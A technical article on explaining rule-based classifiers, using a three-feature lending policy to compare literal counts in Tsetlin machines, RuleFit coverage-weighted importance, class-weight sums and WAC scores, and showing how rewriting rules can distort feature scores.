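# Explaining rule-based classifiers: scores and reasons read from the rules, compared with SHAP

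## Classifiers made of rules, and what it means to explain them

A rule-based classifier sorts inputs into classes by checking if-then conditions, such as "if the applicant has verified income and a guarantor, approve the loan". Such models are appealing because people can read them, but a trained model may have thousands of rules, and reading that many one by one explains very little. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to condense the rules into either a score for each feature or the few facts about an input that determine the decision. Other methods ignore the rules and use only the model's outputs. The best known is SHAP, which uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide an output among the features and can be applied to both rule-based models and neural networks. Rule-based models are useful for comparing the two approaches because explanations can be checked against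 the rules.

### One lending policy in several forms

Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has verified income (a), a guarantor (b) and collateral (c). Each of these is a Boolean feature, 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a string of three bits represents each applicant. The lender approves applicants who have verified income and at least one of the other two. In symbols, the policy is a∧(b∨c), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Below, ¬ means "not".

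A literal is a feature or its negation, such as a or ¬a. A clause joins literals with "and", and it fires on an input when all its literals are true, so a∧¬b fires on applicants with verified income and no guarantor. This is how "clause" is used in the Tsetlin machine literature. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, calls a conjunction a "term" and keeps "clause" for literals joined by "or", as many logicians do. Clauses joined by "or" make a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The lending policy in DNF is (a∧b)∨(a∧c), and one firing clause is enough for approval.

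A decision tree expresses the policy as a sequence of tests. The loan tree first checks whether income is verified and refuses the applicant if it is not. It then approves applicants who have a guarantor, and approves the others only if they have collateral. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) shows how to convert any such tree to DNF for both labels. Each path that ends in a 1 becomes a clause of one formula, and each path that ends in a 0 becomes a clause of a second formula for the opposite decision. For the loan tree, the approval formula is (a∧b)∨(a∧¬b∧c). It is equivalent to the DNF above but contains the literal ¬b, although lacking a guarantor never helps anyone get a loan. The literal appears only because the tree checks for a guarantor before it checks for collateral.

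In a decision list the rules have an order, and the first one that fires decides. The last rule is a default with no conditions, which fires when no earlier rule does (*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, 2021). One list for the lender is: if ¬a, refuse; if b, approve; if c, approve; otherwise refuse. Collateral alone isn't enough for approval under the rule "if c, approve", because the list reaches that rule only for applicants who have passed the first rule's income check. Rivest showed that one can turn any DNF into a decision list by giving every clause the value 1 and adding a default of 0.

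So the same function can have several sets of rules, and what we read from them may depend on which set we have. The form of the rules also affects how hard it is to answer questions about the function. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, studied nine questions a user might ask of a classifier, such as which features are irrelevant to a class or how many inputs fall into it. For decision trees, they found polynomial-time algorithms for all nine. For DNF formulas and decision lists, no such algorithm exists for any of the nine unless P = NP.

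### The Tsetlin machine: rules that vote

In DNF a single bad clause can wrongly approve an applicant, and no other clause can overrule it. Granmo (2018), in *The Tsetlin Machine*, replaced the "or" with a vote to make the classifier more robust to noise. Half of the clauses have positive polarity and vote for label 1 when they fire; the other half have negative polarity and vote against it. The vote sum for an input x is

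$$v(x)=\sum_{j}C_j^{+}(x)-\sum_{j}C_j^{-}(x),$$

where each C is 1 if the clause fires and 0 if it doesn't. The label is 1 when v(x) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, each class has its own clauses and its own vote sum, and the class with the highest sum wins, as *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* (2025) sets out.

Here is a loan classifier of this kind, written by hand. Its positive clauses are a∧b and a∧c. Its negative clauses are ¬a and ¬b∧¬c. With three features there are only eight possible applicants:

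| a b c | Clauses that fire | Vote sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | a∧b, a∧c | 2 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 1 0 | a∧b | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 0 1 | a∧c | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| 1 0 0 | ¬b∧¬c | −1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 1 1 | ¬a | −1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 1 0 | ¬a | −1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 0 1 | ¬a | −1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 0 0 | ¬a, ¬b∧¬c | −2 | 0 (refuse) |

The label column exactly matches the lender's policy, a∧(b∨c). No applicant gets a vote sum of 0, so the treatment of ties makes no difference. Without the negative clauses, no sum could fall below zero and the machine would approve everybody. In this example, the positive clauses joined by "or" give the approval policy and the negative clauses joined by "or" give its exact opposite, so positive and negative clauses never fire on the same applicant. The design of a Tsetlin machine does not guarantee this separation in a learned machine, where a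 decision is in general a balance of votes for and against.

Two of the approved applicants are enough to show most of the differences between explanation methods. Applicant 1 is (1,1,0), with verified income and a guarantor but no collateral. Applicant 2 is (1,1,1) and has all three.

### Why a machine ends up with thousands of clauses

A real Tsetlin machine learns its clauses from labelled examples using Tsetlin automata, simple counters that date from the Soviet Union of the early 1960s. Each automaton has 2N states and controls whether one literal is included in one clause. The literal is left out in one half of the states and included in the other. Rewards move the automaton deeper into its current half, and penalties move it towards the middle and eventually across. Each clause needs two automata per feature, one for the feature and one for its negation, so the four loan clauses would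 need 24.

When a training example has label 1, a positive clause can receive what Granmo calls Type I feedback. If the clause fires and a literal is true in the example, the literal's automaton moves towards inclusion with probability (s−1)/s. Otherwise, it moves towards exclusion with the much smaller probability 1/s. A larger s, which the user chooses, produces longer and more specific clauses. When the example has label 0 and the clause fires, Type II feedback pushes literals that are false in the example towards inclusion. Once one of them enters the clause, the clause stops firing on that example. For negative clauses, the labels that lead to each type of feedback are swapped.

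Not every clause receives feedback every time. The user also sets a target T for the vote sum, and on an example with label 1 the probability that a given positive clause receives feedback is

$$\frac{T-\max(-T,\min(T,v))}{2T}.$$

With T = 4, this is 0.5 at a vote sum of 0, 0.25 at a sum of 2, and 0 once the sum reaches 4. In *A Scheme for Continuous Input to the Tsetlin Machine* (2019), Abeyrathna, Granmo and colleagues describe the result as a kind of freezing, in which clauses stop changing once enough of them recognise a pattern, and the remaining clauses are free to find other patterns.

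This spreads the clauses over the data but also repeats some of them. A pattern needs about T votes before feedback fades, and those votes may well come from copies of a single clause. The user chooses the number of clauses, and a large number often helps. In *Extending the Tsetlin Machine With Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability*, Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin (2021) trained machines on a small bankruptcy dataset of 250 companies, with six features that each take one of three values. In a machine with ten clauses, all five negative clauses contained the same two literals, so the copies worked as a weight. Two clauses were enough to state almost the whole rule, which is that a company goes bankrupt if its competitiveness is rated negative. Yet some training runs missed the best solution, and the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that suits unbalanced classes), averaged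 over 50 runs, peaked at 2,000 clauses and 3,622 literals. When the researchers gave each clause an integer weight in place of copies, the score peaked at 500 clauses and 379 literals.

Larger tasks use more clauses. In *torchtsetlin*, Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026) reran published set-ups with 800 clauses per class for breast cancer data, 2,000 for handwritten digits and 10,000 for film reviews. In a separate test, they went up to 64,000. Each clause is still a readable sentence, but Halenka, Granmo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines*, consider it intractable to inspect hundreds or thousands of them by hand, and use scores to rank the features instead.

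### Turning numbers into bits

A rule learner of this kind needs Boolean inputs, so numbers such as incomes and ages have to be encoded as bits. Tsetlin machines usually use the thermometer encoding, in which each bit records whether the value has reached one of a series of thresholds. Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, give the example of a quantity between 0 and 10 with thresholds at 1, 2, …, 10. The value 5.5 has reached only the first five, so it becomes 1111100000. The third bit means "at least 3", and the negation of the seventh means "less than 7". A clause with both of these literals describes the interval from 3 up to but not including 7.

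The alternative is one-hot encoding, in which a single bit marks the bin that holds the value. Romaszewski and Głomb (2026), in *Spectral Haar Binarizer*, point out that thermometer encoding preserves the order of the values, while one-hot encoding gives the clauses separate ranges. In either case, the choice of thresholds limits what the rules can express. Too few thresholds lose information that separates the classes, and too many add bits and make the clauses harder to learn. The rules can still be readable, since the encoders in torchtsetlin keep the original feature names, so a rule can contain "worst_perimeter>=105.9" instead of x37.

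Thermometer bits depend on one another, which causes trouble for some explanation methods. Ten bits have 1,024 patterns, but only eleven are thermometer codes. The string 1101100000, for example, would describe a number that is at least 4 and also less than 3. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) gives a lending-style example, account age, with thresholds at 180, 365, 730 and 1,825 days. Only five of the sixteen four-bit patterns can occur. A method that changes one bit at a time, or treats the bits as independent, will run the model on accounts that cannot exist. The three loan features have no such constraint, since any combination of income, guarantor and collateral is possible.

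### Explaining what, and in what form

A local explanation concerns one decision and answers questions like "Why was this applicant approved?", while a global explanation concerns the model over all inputs and answers questions like "What does this lender care about?" Collateral plays no part in the approval of Applicant 1, who has none, but it matters to the model as a whole because it gets the applicant (1,0,1) a loan.

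One also has to choose which output to explain. A voting classifier has two, the vote sum and the label that comes from thresholding it, and a feature may look important for one but not the other. If Applicant 2 loses the collateral, the vote sum falls from 2 to 1, but the label stays at "approve". Losing the guarantor as well would change the label to a refusal. Someone who studies how strongly the clauses support approval would probably call collateral important to the original decision. The applicant, who only wants to know whether the loan would still be approved without it, might not. A plain DNF, tree or list has only the label, so this choice doesn't arise.

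Methods also differ in the form of their answer. Some give every feature a score, which makes it easy to rank features and draw a bar chart. Others give a set of features. For Applicant 1, the set would be verified income and the guarantor, because those two facts secure the loan regardless of collateral. A set shows which facts work together, but not which of them counts more. With scores, the reader can see that income and guarantor both rank high, but not that the loan depends on having both.

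These choices are largely independent, and two methods may give different results for a feature only because they reflect different choices. For example, a local score for the vote sum and a local set for the label can seem to contradict each other even when both are correct.

Blakely and Granmo use "closed form" to describe importance scores that follow directly from a machine's clauses, for example by counting how many clauses contain a feature. Computing these scores requires no random sampling, no search through combinations of features and no surrogate (a simpler model fitted to imitate the original). It takes so little computation that the scores can be updated while the machine is still training. They may still not measure a feature's influence on the decision, because the form of the rules can distort them, as the stray ¬b in the loan tree suggests.

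## Counting literals in the clauses of a Tsetlin machine

The simplest way to summarize a Tsetlin machine is to count how often each literal appears in its clauses. Blakely and Granmo gave formulas for this, for the whole model and for single decisions. The formulas are still in use, and Thambawita and colleagues cite them for the global, local and per-pixel importance tools in their torchtsetlin library.

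### The global and local scores

Suppose a machine has m clauses, half of them positive. Write $I_j$ for the set of features that clause j contains in plain form, and $\bar I_j$ for the set it contains in negated form. Every feature k then has two global scores:

$$g[k]=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\ \text{positive}}\mathbf 1\{k\in I_j\},\qquad \bar g[k]=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\ \text{positive}}\mathbf 1\{k\in\bar I_j\}.$$

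The first score is the share of all clauses that are positive and contain the plain literal, and the second is the same share for the negated literal. With several classes, each class has separate scores, taken from its own clauses.

The loan machine has four clauses, and its positive ones are a∧b and a∧c. Verified income (a) is in both, so its global score is 2/4, or 1/2. The guarantor (b) and collateral (c) are in one each, so each scores 1/4. All three negated scores are zero because negated literals appear only in the negative clauses. Income's 1/2 is the highest possible score, since only half of the clauses are positive.

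The local score for an input x counts only the positive clauses that fire on it:

$$l[k,x]=\sum_{j\ \text{positive},\ k\in I_j} C_j(x).$$

For Applicant 1, who has income and a guarantor, only a∧b fires, and the local scores are (1, 1, 0). For Applicant 2, who has all three features, both positive clauses fire, and the scores are (2, 1, 1). These are raw counts, not divided by m. Blakely and Granmo also use a local score for negated literals but never define it. The natural reading is that it is the number of firing positive clauses that contain ¬k.

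The local score l[k,x] is exactly the number of positive votes that would disappear if the feature changed from 1 to 0 and everything else stayed the same. The firing clauses that contain the feature in plain form would stop firing, and no others would. Applicant 2 would lose two positive votes without verified income and one without collateral.

### From bits back to numbers

The formulas score each bit of an encoded number separately. To get a score for the number as a whole, Blakely and Granmo add up the scores of its bits:

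$$\phi(f)=\sum_{k\in f} g[k],\qquad \bar\phi(f)=\sum_{k\in f}\bar g[k].$$

Local scores are added up in the same way. With thresholds at 1, 2, …, 10, a positive clause for "at least 3 and below 7" needs one plain literal and one negated literal, so it adds 1/m to each total.

These totals depend on how a clause expresses its condition. Any value that is at least 3 is also at least 1 and at least 2, so a clause with the first three bits fires on the same values as a clause with only the third, but it adds 3/m to the plain total instead of 1/m. Redundant bits are likely in practice because Type I feedback pushes every true literal of a firing clause towards inclusion, and for an example with the value 5.5, the first five bits are all true. A numeric feature with ten thresholds can get up to ten plain counts from one clause, while a yes-or-no feature can get only one, so a bar chart with both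 kinds will tend to rank the numeric feature too high.

A total also hides which values matter, so Blakely and Granmo add an expression for the influential range of a number. With $f(x_k)$ as the threshold that belongs to bit k, it is

$$R(f)=\Big[\min_{k\in\bar I_j} f(x_k),\ \max_{k\in I_j} f(x_k)\Big].$$

The clause "at least 3 and below 7" has one plain threshold, 3, and one negated threshold, 7, so the formula gives [7, 3], with the endpoints reversed. In the 2021 conference version, Blakely and Granmo corrected a slip in the sentence that explains the formula but left the order unchanged. Swapping the endpoints gives the right answer for any single clause, because a value must reach the largest "at least" threshold and stay under the smallest "below" threshold.

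Swapping the ends isn't enough if the formula pools many clauses. The formula doesn't specify whether j is one clause or all the positive clauses of a class, but the paper's plots show one range per feature and class, which suggests pooling. Suppose a class has two positive clauses, "below 3" and "at least 8". The printed formula gives [3, 8], which looks like a normal range, but neither clause fires on any value from 3 to just below 8. With the ends swapped, the range is empty. When clauses overlap, as with "from 3 to 7" and "from 5 to 9", the swapped version gives 5 to 7, the values on which both fire, and omits those on which only one does. A reader who wants ranges is better off with a separate interval for each clause.

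### What the counts leave out

Blakely and Granmo omit the negative clauses because, they argue, the positive ones contain the features that help to predict the class. But the resulting scores can be misleading. The loan machine, for example, would approve everybody without its negative clauses. If we replace those clauses with ones that can never fire, such as a∧¬a, the global scores are still (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), even though no feature can change the label. The features still move the vote sum between 0 and 2, so the scores reflect something real, but an applicant who used them to learn what the lender cares about would wrongly conclude that these features affect the decision.

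In *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026) also use the negative clauses to score words in text classifiers. For the positive clauses, they subtract each word's negated occurrences from its plain ones, weighting every occurrence by the weight of its clause. They do the same for the negative clauses and subtract the second result from the first. If every clause in the loan machine has weight 1, the positive clauses give (2, 1, 1) and the negative ones give (−1, −1, −1), so the difference is (3, 2, 2). Income gains a point because voting against people without income in effect favours people with it. Finally, they divide positive scores by the largest positive score and negative scores by the size of the most negative one. Positive and negative scores therefore have different scales, so a word at 0.5 doesn't necessarily have the same weight in the clauses as a word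 at −0.5.

Local scores also omit clauses that do not fire on the current input but would if it changed. When an applicant loses a feature, some positive clauses stop firing and some negative ones may start. The table compares the local scores with the resulting change in the vote sum.

| Applicant | Feature lost | Local score | Fall in vote sum | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1,1,0) | income | 1 | 2 | refuse |
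| 1: (1,1,0) | guarantor | 1 | 2 | refuse |
| 2: (1,1,1) | income | 2 | 3 | refuse |
| 2: (1,1,1) | guarantor | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 2: (1,1,1) | collateral | 1 | 1 | approve |

The guarantor has a local score of 1 for both applicants, but without one, Applicant 1 would lose the loan and Applicant 2 would keep it. The vote sum, however, falls by different amounts, because removing the guarantor triggers the negative clause ¬b∧¬c only for Applicant 1. One of the scores that Halenka and colleagues compare is of this type and measures the change in the vote sum of the true class when a literal flips. Computing it requires re-evaluating the clauses for every literal, but no sampling.

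For the refused applicant (1,0,0), no positive clause fires, so every local score is zero. One can still explain the refusal sensibly by treating the negative clauses as positive clauses for a class "refuse". The clause ¬b∧¬c then gives the missing guarantor and the missing collateral one negated count each.

The formulas also do not account for clause length. Each literal of a firing clause gets a full point, however many others there are, so the local scores add up to more than the votes they are supposed to explain. Applicant 1's vote sum is 1 but the scores total 2, and Applicant 2's vote sum is 2 but the scores total 4. A Shapley value would divide the clause's vote among its literals. In the global score, a clause adds 1/m to the score of every feature it contains in plain form, however rarely it fires. If all inputs are equally likely, a clause with two literals on different features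 fires on a quarter of them, while a clause with ten fires on one in 1,024.

The formulas do not include clause weights, although Blakely and Granmo ran their experiments on weighted machines. Suppose one machine has three copies of a∧b and one of a∧c, and another has one a∧b with weight 3 and one a∧c with weight 1. Both machines produce the same votes. In the first, the guarantor appears in three positive clauses and collateral in one. In the second, each appears in one, so the formulas rank them equally. Later variants remove this difference by adding up weights instead of counting clauses.

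Even with weights and negative clauses, a global score can be a poor guide to what a model predicts. Shende and colleagues trained machines to label short texts with 28 emotions, some very rare. Two of their three training methods produced machines that never predicted "grief" on the test set, giving an F1 score of 0.00. For both, the highest-scoring words for grief still included "die", "mourn" and "RIP". The clauses had learned relevant words, but their votes were never enough to assign the label.

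### Splitting a rule without changing the model

A good test of any score read from rules is to rewrite the rules without changing what the model does. For example, a simpler lender might approve everyone with verified income and nobody else. The model then needs only one positive clause, a, and one negative clause, ¬a, and the guarantor scores zero. We can replace a with a∧b and a∧¬b. Everyone with verified income either has a guarantor or doesn't, so exactly one of the new clauses fires whenever a did. Splitting ¬a into ¬a∧b and ¬a∧¬b keeps the numbers of positive and negative clauses equal. Every vote sum and label stays the same. Income still has a global score of 1/2, but the guarantor now scores 1/4 in plain form and 1/4 in negated form, though it has no influence on the output.

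Learning can produce such splits by itself. Suppose half of the people with verified income have a guarantor, and the user has set s = 4. When the clause a fires, Type I feedback moves the automaton for b towards inclusion with probability 3/4 if the person has a guarantor, and towards exclusion with probability 1/4 if not. The two cases are equally common, so on average the automaton drifts towards including b. The same happens with ¬b, and whichever is included first then causes the other to be excluded. Under these assumptions, the drift is towards inclusion whenever s is above 2. The ten benchmark set-ups that Thambawita and colleagues collected from earlier work use values from 2.75 to 10. Other models have less of this problem. Shende and colleagues, for example, used s = 1.1 for film reviews, a value at which the drift is towards exclusion.

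An obvious fix is to subtract the negated count from the plain count. Halenka and colleagues define such a net score, using clause weights, and an alternative that adds the two counts. For the split rule, the guarantor's net global score is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, as it should be. Adding the counts would give 1/2, the same as for income.

But the cancellation works only if a feature appears equally often in plain and negated form. The clause a is also equivalent to the three clauses a∧b, a∧¬b∧c and a∧¬b∧¬c, since exactly one of them fires whenever a is true. In these clauses b appears once in plain form and twice in negated form, so the subtraction gives it a negative score even though it has no effect on the output. Including the negative clauses fixes this only if they are split in the same way.

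Subtraction can also give a score of zero to a feature that matters. Blakely and Granmo give the example of a machine for exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is true. In our notation, its positive clauses are a∧¬b and ¬a∧b, and its negative clauses are a∧b and ¬a∧¬b. Changing b always changes the label, yet b's net score is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The split lending machine has the same four clauses, but with the polarities of a∧b and ¬a∧b exchanged. In both machines, b appears once plain and once negated among the positive clauses, and likewise among the negative ones. Any formula that uses only these four counts therefore gives b the same score in both, although b is irrelevant to the lending machine and crucial to the XOR machine. The difference shows only in which literals occur together.

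For a single decision, the subtraction doesn't work even with an equal split. If an applicant has a guarantor, none of the firing clauses can contain ¬b, so there is nothing to subtract. In the split machine, an applicant with income and a guarantor gets a net local score of 1 for each, as if the guarantor had helped as much as the income. An applicant with income but no guarantor gets −1 for the guarantor. The guarantor scores cancel only when averaged over many applicants, which doesn't correct the score for either of these two.

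### Counting over image patches

In the machines considered so far, each literal refers to a fixed input feature. In a convolutional Tsetlin machine, which classifies images, each clause instead describes a small square patch, and the machine tests the clause at every position in the image. A clause fires if it matches at least one patch. Besides literals for pixels, a clause can contain literals for the patch's position, in thermometer encoding, so it can be restricted to patches in the lower half of the image, for example. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) extends the literal counts to these models. In its machines, all classes share one pool of clauses, and each clause has a separate weight for every class. A clause is positive for the classes where its weight is above zero.

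To explain one prediction, their procedure finds the image patches that each positive clause matches. At each of those places, it adds the clause's pixel literals, multiplied by the clause's weight, to a blank picture, with plain and negated literals on separate layers. It then subtracts the negated layer from the plain one. For black-and-white digits, the result is red where the clauses require a pixel to be on and blue where they require it to be off. As with the loan applicants, the two never cancel, because a given pixel is either on or off and matching clauses cannot require both. Regions where no matching clause has a literal stay black.

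Every coloured pixel in this picture comes from a literal that was true of that pixel. The brightness is harder to interpret, because a clause votes once however many patches it matches, but the procedure draws it at every match. A clause that matches plain dark background might be drawn fifty times, while a clause with the same weight that matches one informative corner is drawn once.

A global picture of a class is harder to make because no image fixes the positions of the clauses. Shende and colleagues give the example of a coordinate with seven possible values, 0 to 6, encoded in six bits. A clause that includes the first and fourth bits requires the coordinate to be at least 1 and at least 4, so it can match equally well at 4, 5 or 6. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, a 10 by 10 patch has 361 possible positions, and a clause without position literals could match at any of them. Shende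 and colleagues therefore consider an exact picture of a class impossible.

The approximation is called patch counting. During training, the program records how often each clause matches at each position, and it later turns these frequencies into weights. The global procedure places the literals of each positive clause at every position its position literals allow, multiplied by the frequency for that position and by the clause's weight. It then sums the results and again subtracts the negated layer from the plain one.

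The approximation is better when each clause consistently matches in the same part of the image. On a dataset of celebrity faces, most clauses mainly matched in one region, and for those the picture should be fairly accurate. A clause that matches all over the image produces a blur, even though it needs only one match to vote. The frequencies also come from the training images, so the picture depends on those images as well as on the rules. Two machines with identical clauses could have different pictures if the faces in one training set were further to the left. And because the procedure adds up all the clauses, it merges alternative patterns, such as a seven with a crossbar and a seven without one, into an image that may resemble neither.

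This makes surprising pictures hard to interpret. In the 2026 work on film reviews and emotions, Shende and colleagues also applied the global procedure to machines trained to recognise 40 attributes of faces. For "wearing a necktie", the picture from conventionally trained machines highlighted the face and not the area where a tie would be. The machines may have learned to recognise the kind of face that usually appears with a tie. But the picture includes only positive clauses, and it doesn't show how often those clauses decide the label. A more direct test would be to cover the tie in photographs and see whether the label changes.

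## Weighting rules by their coefficients and coverage

Plain literal counts leave out both clause weights and coverage, the share of inputs on which a clause fires. A clause that fires on 98 of every 100 loan applicants gives almost all of them the same vote, so it does little to tell them apart. A clause that fires on 50 of the 100 tells them apart much better, yet both clauses add the same amount to the count. Statisticians had found a way to include both weight and coverage ten years before the first Tsetlin machine.

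### RuleFit

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, describe a method called RuleFit, which predicts with a weighted sum of rules. It takes the rules from several hundred small decision trees. Each node below the root becomes a rule that joins all the tests on the path to it, so a tree with six leaves provides ten rules. One example rule picks out unmarried people aged 18 to 33 who rent their home, and it raises the predicted odds that they go to bars and night clubs. A regression then gives each rule a coefficient $w_k$:

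$$F(x)=w_0+\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x),$$

where $r_k(x)$ is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it doesn't. The regression includes a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to exactly zero. Out of 5,000 candidate rules, typically about 10% remain. RuleFit can also include numeric features as ordinary linear terms, which the loan example doesn't need. The vote sum of a Tsetlin machine has the same form, with coefficients of 1 and −1, so RuleFit's importance scores work for it too.

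If $s_k$ is the rule's coverage in the training data, its local and global importance are

$$I_k(x)=|w_k|\,|r_k(x)-s_k|,\qquad I_k=|w_k|\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)}.$$

A rule's local score is the size of the change in the prediction for an input when we delete the rule and adjust the constant to keep the average prediction the same. Its global score is the root-mean-square of the local scores over all inputs. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019) explains that a rule's effect depends on how much its value varies between inputs as well as on its coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, a rule that fires on half of the inputs has a global score of 0.5, while one that fires on 98% has a score of 0.14.

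A rule that fires on 2% of inputs also gets 0.14. This makes sense because we can replace any rule with its opposite, flip the sign of its coefficient and adjust the constant without changing any prediction. The local scores show where each rule matters. The 2% rule scores 0.98 on the few inputs where it fires and 0.02 elsewhere, while the 98% rule scores 0.98 on the few inputs where it doesn't fire and 0.02 elsewhere.

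To get from rules to features, Friedman and Popescu divide each rule's importance equally among its features and add up the shares. Here are the rule scores for the loan machine if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common:

| Clause | Coefficient | Coverage | Global | Applicant 1 (1,1,0) | Applicant 2 (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a∧b | 1 | 1/4 | 0.43 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| a∧c | 1 | 1/4 | 0.43 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
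| ¬a | −1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ¬b∧¬c | −1 | 1/4 | 0.43 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Income gets half of the importance of a∧b and of a∧c, and all of the importance of ¬a. The global scores for income, guarantor and collateral are therefore about (0.93, 0.43, 0.43). The local scores are (1, 1/2, 1/4) for Applicant 1 and (5/4, 1/2, 1/2) for Applicant 2.

Collateral scores 1/4 for Applicant 1, who has none. Half of this score comes from a∧c, which would have added a vote if the applicant had collateral. The other half comes from ¬b∧¬c and is misplaced. That clause does not fire because the applicant has a guarantor, and the lack of collateral, if anything, brings it closer to firing. Collateral still gets half of the clause's credit because the credit is split equally between the two features.

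The scores also depend on the mix of applicants. If 95% of them have verified income, and the other two features remain evenly split and independent, the clause ¬a fires on only 5% of applicants. Income's global importance falls to 0.72, and the importance of the guarantor and collateral rises to 0.47 each, although the rules are the same. The score is then a sensible measure of what separates this lender's actual customers, but it describes the policy poorly.

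Methods differ in how they split a rule's importance when a numeric feature has both a lower and an upper limit. For a rule that requires verified income and an age from 30 to 50, Friedman and Popescu divide by the number of features, so income and age get half each. The software in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) divides by the number of conditions, so age gets two thirds because its two limits count separately.

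RuleFit's importance scores are unreliable when we rewrite the rules without changing the model. For the simpler lender who looks only at income, the clauses a and ¬a give income a global importance of 1 and the guarantor 0. When we split these into a∧b, a∧¬b, ¬a∧b and ¬a∧¬b, income and the guarantor score 0.87 each. The plain literal counts still ranked income first.

RuleFit's penalty makes such splits less likely because it adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. The rule a with a coefficient of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while the pair a∧b and a∧¬b, each with a coefficient of 1, adds 2 for the same predictions. But the regression can use a only if it is among the candidate rules. A tree that tests for a guarantor before income provides a∧b and a∧¬b, but not a by itself.

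### Clause weights in Tsetlin machines

In the integer-weighted machine of Abeyrathna and colleagues, where weights take the place of repeated clauses, the vote sum becomes

$$v(x)=\sum_j w_j^{+}C_j^{+}(x)-\sum_j w_j^{-}C_j^{-}(x).$$

A clause's weight can change only when the clause fires and the machine has selected it for feedback. The weight goes up by one if the clause was right to fire and down by one if it was wrong. Accurate clauses thus gain enough votes to determine the output individually, while inaccurate ones do so only in combination. On average across the datasets tested, the weighted machine used 6.5 times fewer literals than an ordinary one. A clause that rarely fires has few chances to gain weight, so the weights probably also reflect coverage to some extent.

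Halenka and colleagues use such weights to score features. For class c and feature f, they define

$$W^{+}_{c,f}=\sum_{\ell\in c}w_\ell\,I^{+}_{\ell,f},\qquad W^{-}_{c,f}=\sum_{\ell\in c}w_\ell\,I^{-}_{\ell,f},$$

where the sums run over the clauses of the class. The net score is $W^+-W^-$, and a variant uses $W^++W^-$. They do not define the two indicators, but the natural reading is that $I^+$ marks a plain literal and $I^-$ a negated one. They also leave it unclear whether a clause that votes against the class has a negative weight. This matters a great deal. With negative weights, the loan features have net scores of (3, 2, 2) and summed scores of (1, 0, 0). If all the weights are positive, the results swap, and the net scores are (1, 0, 0). The signed weights give the more sensible net scores, since all three features help applicants.

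Several of their rankings then combine the classes and drop the sign:

- CW-Sum adds up the absolute class scores, each multiplied by a weight for the class.
- CW-Feat also adds them up, but weights each one by its share of the feature's total.
- TM-Weight ignores the sums and takes the largest absolute weight of any clause that contains the feature.

Suppose one feature has absolute scores of 3 and 1 for two classes, and another has 2 and 2. With equal class weights, CW-Sum ranks them equally. CW-Feat gives the first feature a score of 3/4·3 + 1/4·1 = 2.5 and the second a score of 2, so it favours features that point to a particular class. Halenka and colleagues found that such simple scores often do as well as explanation methods from neural networks, with far less computation.

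### Counting only the clauses that fire

The class-weight sums depend only on the trained machine. To explain particular predictions, Clarke, Cmelo and colleagues (2026), in *The Tsetlin Machine: A "Third Way" in QSAR Modeling*, define the WAC score, short for weights, activations and clauses. Their models predict whether a molecule is active against a biological target, using bits that record which chemical fragments it contains. For one input x, the score of a literal l is

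$$\mathrm{WAC}_l(x)=\sum_j w_j\,C_j(x)\,\mathbf 1\{l\in\text{clause }j\}.$$

Here $w_j$ is negative for clauses that vote against activity. Plain and negated literals have separate scores. Clarke and colleagues add up the scores over a chosen set of molecules, such as the ten with the highest predicted activity, for a local explanation of that group, or over the whole test or training set for a global one. They need a summary because even one prediction involves many rules. In an 800-clause model for the μ-opioid receptor, the target of morphine, an average of 68 clauses fired on each of the five top-ranked test molecules. Clarke and colleagues report that the explanations agree well with known chemistry.

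For the two approved loan applicants, the WAC scores equal the local literal counts, because every clause has one vote and only positive clauses fire. The refused applicant (1,0,0), whose literal counts were all zero, gets WAC scores of −1 for ¬b and −1 for ¬c.

Over a set of inputs, WAC treats coverage very differently from RuleFit. In WAC, a clause with one vote that fires on 98 of 100 inputs adds 98 to the score of each of its literals, and one that fires on 50 adds 50. RuleFit gives the same two clauses 0.14 and 0.5. A literal may therefore have a high global WAC score even if it supports almost every input equally and doesn't help distinguish them. Comparing the literal's average score in a selected group with its average over the whole set would reveal this.

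### Word scores and what they leave open

The word score that Shende and colleagues use for text includes both kinds of clause but not their coverage. If clauses that vote against the class have negative weights, we can write their procedure, before the final scaling, as one sum:

$$S_f=\sum_j w_j\left(\mathbf 1\{f\in I_j\}-\mathbf 1\{f\in\bar I_j\}\right).$$

This is the net score of Halenka and colleagues with signed weights, so it is also zero for both features of the XOR machine. The table compares the scores on the loan machine, using all eight applicants as the data.

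| Score | Signed | Uses negative clauses | Data needed after training | Income, guarantor, collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, global | No | Yes | Coverage of each rule | 0.93, 0.43, 0.43 |
| Net class-weight sum | Yes | Yes, but with unclear sign | None | 3, 2, 2 or 1, 0, 0 |
| WAC, summed | Yes | Yes | The inputs to explain | Plain: 4, 2, 2; negated: −4, −2, −2 |
| Word score, unscaled | Yes | Yes | None | 3, 2, 2 |

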